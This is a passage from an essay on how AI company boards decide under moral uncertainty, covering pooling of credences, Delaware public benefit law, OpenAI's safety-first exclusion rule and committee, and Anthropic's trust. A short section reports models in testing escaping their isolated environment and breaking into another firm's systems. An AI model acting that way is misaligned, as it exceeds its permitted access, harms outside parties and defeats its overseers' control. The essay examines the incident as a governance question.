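| Save the patient | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.61 |

With the adjusted credences, MEC requires the robot to save the patient, contrary to both theories. Szabo and Modgil compare this to a well-known puzzle about admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. In their account, each department admitted a higher proportion of women than of men, but the university as a whole admitted a lower proportion, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. Szabo and Modgil don't think the robot's choice is a mistake.

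The patient comes out ahead mainly because the two-level theory gives higher scores to both options and has more weight when the robot scores the patient. Doubts about a prediction are doubts about facts, so the robot could deal with them by lowering its estimate of how many people the insulin would save.

The result doesn't count against a board that uses MEC in the ordinary way, because when the credences are the same for every option, an option that scores higher on every theory also has a higher average. But a board could accidentally let its credences vary between options. If it trusted the balancing theory less when judging Release than when judging Restrict, because sales forecasts for a general release were less reliable, it could choose an option that every theory ranked lower.

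### Whose moral views should count

All of these methods start from the directors' own opinions. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, ask whose credences matter when a government decides under moral uncertainty. They describe three possibilities: a particular person's credences, the credences it would be rational to have, and a group's combined credences. The group could be everybody in society, everybody reasonable, or only the people making the decision. Barrett and Schmidt leave this open.

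#### The directors' own ethics

When directors follow their own consciences, which is natural since they have to answer for their votes, the company's policy depends on who sits on the board. The people exposed to the risk have no say in those appointments. If the director with 30% credence retires and the replacement has none, the board's credence falls from 10% to zero, although nobody has learned anything new about ethics.

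The company's decisions would depend less on who is appointed to the board if it asked which credences are rational. That would probably rule out a credence of exactly zero in the lexical theory. The directors could still disagree within the rational range, but none of them could dismiss the others' doubts entirely.

#### The company's mission

Directors could instead see themselves as trustees, who follow instructions whether or not they would have written them. List and Pettit describe groups that must decide according to set principles, and include companies bound by policies that their shareholders have endorsed. A trustee on the board would ask whether the company's *mission* puts public safety first, and might be fairly confident that it does while having no credence in the lexical theory.

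This could change the vote. If Cleo concluded that the mission gave safety lexical priority, she would join Ada on all three questions. The board would then block the release whether it voted on the premises or on the conclusion. But a mission may not settle the matter. Anthropic's filing and its chief executive's pledge, for example, support different theories. Trustees who disagree about what such documents mean would have to pool their interpretations, and would face the same problems again.

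#### The people exposed to the risk

The strongest case for looking outside the company is that its directors would be imposing a danger on people who never agreed to it. Some political philosophers hold that a government may enforce a law only if the law can be justified to every reasonable person, a requirement known as the *public justification principle*. Barrett and Schmidt tentatively conclude that moral uncertainty doesn't support this principle as an exceptionless rule, but that governments should give it a lot of weight and override it only when the moral stakes are high.

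Part of their argument is that when reasonable people object to a law, there is a significant chance that the objectors are right. They also argue that someone unsure which moral theory is true should lean against coercive laws, because many theories treat coercion as wrong in itself and no plausible theory treats *failing* to coerce that way. The same reasoning would count against Release. Selling an AI model isn't coercion, but people can't opt out of the risk of a mass-casualty event, and many theories treat endangering someone as worse than failing to benefit them.

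How far it leans depends on what counts as justifying an option to somebody. Barrett and Schmidt favour a low bar, under which people need only find a law tolerable. In their example, two reasonable people both think having no law would be disastrous. One possible law is acceptable to both, and each of two others is great for one person and disastrous for the other, by their own standards. The acceptable law passes, and MEC would probably choose it too. Restrict resembles the acceptable law, but someone who gives safety lexical priority doesn't think Delay is disastrous. If an option has to be better than doing nothing, that person will reject both Restrict and Release. Restrict passes only if people who would prefer Delay find a risk of 1 in 1,000 tolerable.

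The board could also pool the public's moral credences, but neither formula works well for a large population. Somebody will have some credence in the lexical theory, so linear pooling with infinite stakes will always lead to Delay. Geometric pooling gives no answer if one person is certain the theory is true and another is certain it is false.

People's attitudes to risk may be easier to use than their moral theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a government that can either reduce air pollution, which would lengthen everyone's life by about six months, or prevent fatal traffic accidents, which would raise average lifespan by three months but spare a few people a catastrophe. A cautious person might prefer the second policy for themselves. Lara Buchak argues that a decision-maker should judge the effects on people by those people's own attitudes to risk, where these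 are known. If the public would give up a lot to avoid a small chance of disaster, the company should be equally cautious, even if its directors are bolder. Luc Bovens argues that it can be reasonable to be more cautious on other people's behalf than they would be themselves. On his view, a board could reasonably hold a model back even if most of the people at risk would have accepted the danger.

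## Priority rules that AI companies have adopted

Company law and a company's charter limit which decision rules its directors can use. They determine which interests directors must consider, and OpenAI's charter also determines which ones directors must sometimes ignore.

### A duty to balance, without weights

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations governed by Delaware law. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board to run such a company "in a manner that balances" the stockholders' financial interests, "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct", and a public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation.

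The law sets no weights and hardly restricts the ones directors choose. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The first two conditions are procedural. Only the third concerns the decision itself, and a decision has to be close to senseless to fail it.

In the release example, directors who had studied the test results and had no personal stake in the outcome could probably defend any of the three options. Each option is best at some balancing weight, so the statute works much like Levi's rule would if almost every weight were acceptable.

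A Delaware court first ruled on these duties in July 2026. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, needed money, and its board agreed to a deal that could raise some existing investors' share of the company from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value for its stockholders. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance competing interests, and dismissed the claims.

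The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) stresses that these directors "can and must balance". A board that resolved always to put safety first, however small the gain, would arguably not be balancing. But the protection that lets a board favour investors would also make this resolution hard to challenge in court.

The people exposed to the risk can't enforce the duty, because only stockholders can sue over it. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, at least $2 million worth if that is less. At the $83 a share that investors paid in the public offering of Anthropic (2026), $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A wealthy safety campaigner could afford that, as could an investor who thinks the company is too cautious.

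The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the measures of success, and it doesn't have to publish the report unless the company's rules require it.

### Excluding investors from safety decisions

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later set up a for-profit business under its control. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In October 2025, they agreed not to oppose a version that kept the nonprofit in control and included a list of commitments.

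Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only the company's mission on "safety and security issues" and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity.

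This is an exclusion rule, which removes certain reasons from a decision. A lexical rule uses the lesser reasons, but only to break ties. Directors who follow a lexical rule would therefore choose licensing an older, harmless model over Delay, because licensing is just as safe and honours investor commitments worth 3 points. Directors who follow the exclusion rule cannot count those points, so they have no reason to prefer licensing unless it also serves the mission.

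Once both options had passed, a sensible board might stop considering safety and choose between them on commercial grounds. The exclusion rule would then give the same answer as the lexical theory. The memorandum doesn't settle whether directors may do this.

The lexical theory puts non-endangerment first, whereas OpenAI's rule puts its mission first, and that mission covers benefits to humanity as well as dangers. Suppose directors judge that Release would do the public 8 points of good and Restrict 5, and they subtract half a point for every 1 in 1,000 of risk. Release scores 8 − 2.5 = 5.5, Restrict scores 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, and Delay scores 0. The directors could then choose Release, the most dangerous option, without considering investors' interests at all.

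| Decision | Lexical theory | OpenAI's exclusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, or license an older model at no extra risk | license, because it honours more commitments | either, unless the mission favours one |
| Release, Restrict or Delay | Delay | whichever best serves the mission |
| Whether to lobby against a law that would make AI slightly safer but reduce sales | don't lobby | balance all the interests, if lobbying isn't a safety issue |

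Investors' interests can also count indirectly, as a means to the mission. A director could argue that the company needs money to pursue its mission, that investors will stop providing it if the company breaks its commitments, and that the mission therefore requires a release. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had opposed the original plan, warns of a similar problem. It notes that one of OpenAI's policy submissions could be read as treating useful AI tools as the main way to advance the mission. If that reading were right, almost anything that helped sales would help the mission, and excluding investors' interests would make little difference.

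The undertakings commit the company to the principles of the OpenAI Charter, which include a promise to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Keeping that promise would cost investors a great deal, so the mission can't simply mean commercial success.

### The boundary of "safety and security"

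OpenAI's directors have the ordinary duty to balance on matters outside safety and security, so it matters a lot which decisions count as "safety and security". The memorandum doesn't define the phrase, except to include everything that the company's safety committee decides. Not For Private Gain criticizes the exclusion rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

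Moving a decision out of the safety category changes the weight of investors' interests from zero to whatever the directors think appropriate. Suppose another month of testing would cut the risk of a release by 1 in 1,000 but lose 1 point of investor commitments. If the length of testing is a safety issue, the directors can't consider the loss to investors, and should approve the month unless the delay would harm the mission. If it is a budget issue, directors with a balancing weight of 0.5 will refuse, because the month gains half a point and loses a whole one. When they later decide on the release itself, they will ignore investors as the rule requires, but the model will be more dangerous than it would have been with the extra month of testing.

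This rule resembles a deal in a moral parliament in which delegates who put the mission first make the safety decisions, and delegates who weigh it against other goals make all the others. A lawyer could draft the rule without knowing about moral uncertainty.

However, imaginary delegates can renegotiate when the stakes change, while a fixed boundary stays the same. The exclusion rule applies to a trivial safety question even if the answer will cost investors a fortune, but if lobbying falls outside the boundary, the rule doesn't apply to a lobbying campaign that could greatly increase the danger to the public.

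### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's nonprofit has a Safety and Security Committee with an effective right of approval over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safeguards and can halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, although he may attend all the company's board meetings.

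Letting the committee go beyond the thresholds helps with small risks that add up, because it could allow two releases and stop the third. But outsiders can't check a discretionary power as easily as a published limit. In bargaining terms, the committee has a veto, and the release is delayed if it refuses to agree.

Kolter testified about the committee in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain's (2026) review of the undertakings, he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". At other times, the committee's requests for more data had also caused delays. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

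The committee does use its power, but the reasons for its two requests are not public. The company did not resist them, perhaps because it accepted that the mission governs safety decisions, or perhaps because the delays cost it very little. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test of a public benefit corporation comes when the public benefit is costly.

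In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another company's systems. Not For Private Gain says this raises doubts about whether directors had considered only the mission, and asks whether the committee knew about earlier warning signs. The incident is weak evidence about what the directors considered, because people who care only about safety also make mistakes. It bears more directly on whether the committee can supervise a large company.

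#### Staffing and overlapping boards

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. If so, the committee gets most of its information from the people it supervises.

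The undertakings also required the nonprofit to have a second director, besides Kolter, who doesn't sit on the company's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, the nonprofit met this requirement in September, about six weeks before the deadline, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was appointed. The nonprofit's other nine directors also sit on the company's board.

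Those nine must decide differently depending on their role. As directors of the nonprofit, they must be loyal to the mission. As directors of the company, they must consider only the mission on safety questions and balance it against investors' interests on everything else. The undertakings require annual training on these duties, which may help an honest director keep the roles apart. But nobody can inspect a director's reasons or tell from a decision to release whether the director was thinking about the share price.

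The excluded interests can also exert pressure in other ways. Not For Private Gain notes that stockholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit owned about 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that the prospect of more shares could make the committee favour speed.

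#### OpenAI's response

After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of the training and testing of its next major model until it could meet stricter security requirements. It also said it would update its Preparedness Framework, which sets its risk thresholds, and that the safety committee would oversee the investigation.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will evaluate its models' alignment and its safeguards and monitoring systems. Information from outside the company's own staff could reduce the committee's uncertainty about how dangerous a model is, but not about how much danger the mission allows.

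The attorneys general provide another check, which the Delaware statute lacks. The Delaware Department of Justice explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The attorney general can therefore act for people who own no shares. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the July incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

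A fine gives directors one more cost to weigh, whereas the exclusion rule forbids them to do that weighing at all. Under a California law, OpenAI faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework, a safety policy that Not For Private Gain considers weaker than the Preparedness Framework. A $1 million fine is about a millionth of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March 2026.

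#### The annual report and a possible listing

OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had not published the first by September 2026, when the Not For Private Gain coalition set out what the report should contain. The coalition wants OpenAI to explain what counts as a safety and security decision, when and how the committee has delayed models, and what staff and money the committee has. Readers would learn much more about how the exclusion rule works from the answers than from the rule's wording.

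OpenAI may also sell shares to the public. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reports that it filed confidentially in June 2026 but had not made a final decision on timing. Not For Private Gain cites later reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner.

A stock market listing need not change the exclusion rule. But the nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, which its board could give up. The nonprofit would have to give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to weaker rights for those shares. A listing would make it easier for stockholders to sue over the duty to balance. At the March valuation, they must together hold about $17 billion of shares to bring a case, but $2 million would be enough once the company was on a national exchange.

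### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic relies on who chooses its directors. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states the duty to balance without an exception for safety. It also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and no financial interest in the company.

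The trustees are also supposed to balance interests, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes them as independent enough to weigh the public's alongside the stockholders'. Under the trust, then, decisions still rest on balancing rather than on a lexical or exclusion rule. The weights come from directors chosen by people with no financial stake in the company, which is one answer to whose moral views should count.

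In the release example, suppose two of a board's five directors have a balancing weight of 0.5, and the other three, elected by the trust, have weights of 3, 8 and 8. A majority prefers Restrict to Release, and a different majority prefers Restrict to Delay, so the board restricts the model. If the trust replaced the director whose weight is 3 with one whose weight is 0.5, the board would release it. The trust's influence depends on what the directors it elects believe, which the company's rules don't specify.

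Anthropic says the trust's role is to select directors and advise the board and the company's leaders. This gives the trust slower and less direct influence over a release than OpenAI's committee has. But the directors it selects vote on budgets and lobbying as well as releases, so nobody has to decide which of these are safety issues.

Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company in practice until enough of them leave, and thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

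Amodei's pledge to take as long as safety requires matters more under this arrangement than it would at a company with an exclusion rule in its charter, because it is a promise about how one of the most powerful people in the company will use wide discretion. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would be willing to sacrifice for safety. Meanwhile, investors' claims have grown. The November offering came to $81.3 billion, or about $93.5 billion with the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy.

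### Google DeepMind and the traditional corporation

Google DeepMind has a similar mission but a different legal form. Lévesque points out that its parent company, Alphabet, is a traditional for-profit corporation, so the statutory duty to balance doesn't apply to it. Google included the motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the Associated Press notes that the motto was not legally binding.

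Simmerman and colleagues explain that the ultimate purpose of directors' decisions in a traditional Delaware corporation is to advance stockholder value. This limits directors most when someone wants to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner.

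A traditional corporation can still be cautious, because disasters are expensive and directors have a lot of freedom in everyday decisions. But if its directors cared only about stockholder value, they would be following a single theory that gives public safety no weight of its own. Stockholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so a 0.5% risk of ruin is an expected loss of at most 0.5% of the company's value. A release that carries this risk but would otherwise raise that value by 1% is worth more to them than the risk it carries, whether the disaster would kill a hundred people or a million.

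Lévesque argues that the differences in legal form matter less than they seem to, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interests. Kolter's testimony suggests that this isn't true of every conflict, but two delays of unknown length are only a small exception. Lévesque attributes the pattern to companies' need to keep attracting investment, because training and running AI systems is so expensive. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider stockholders when they decide whether a model is safe to release, but the company will still need investors' money to build the next one.
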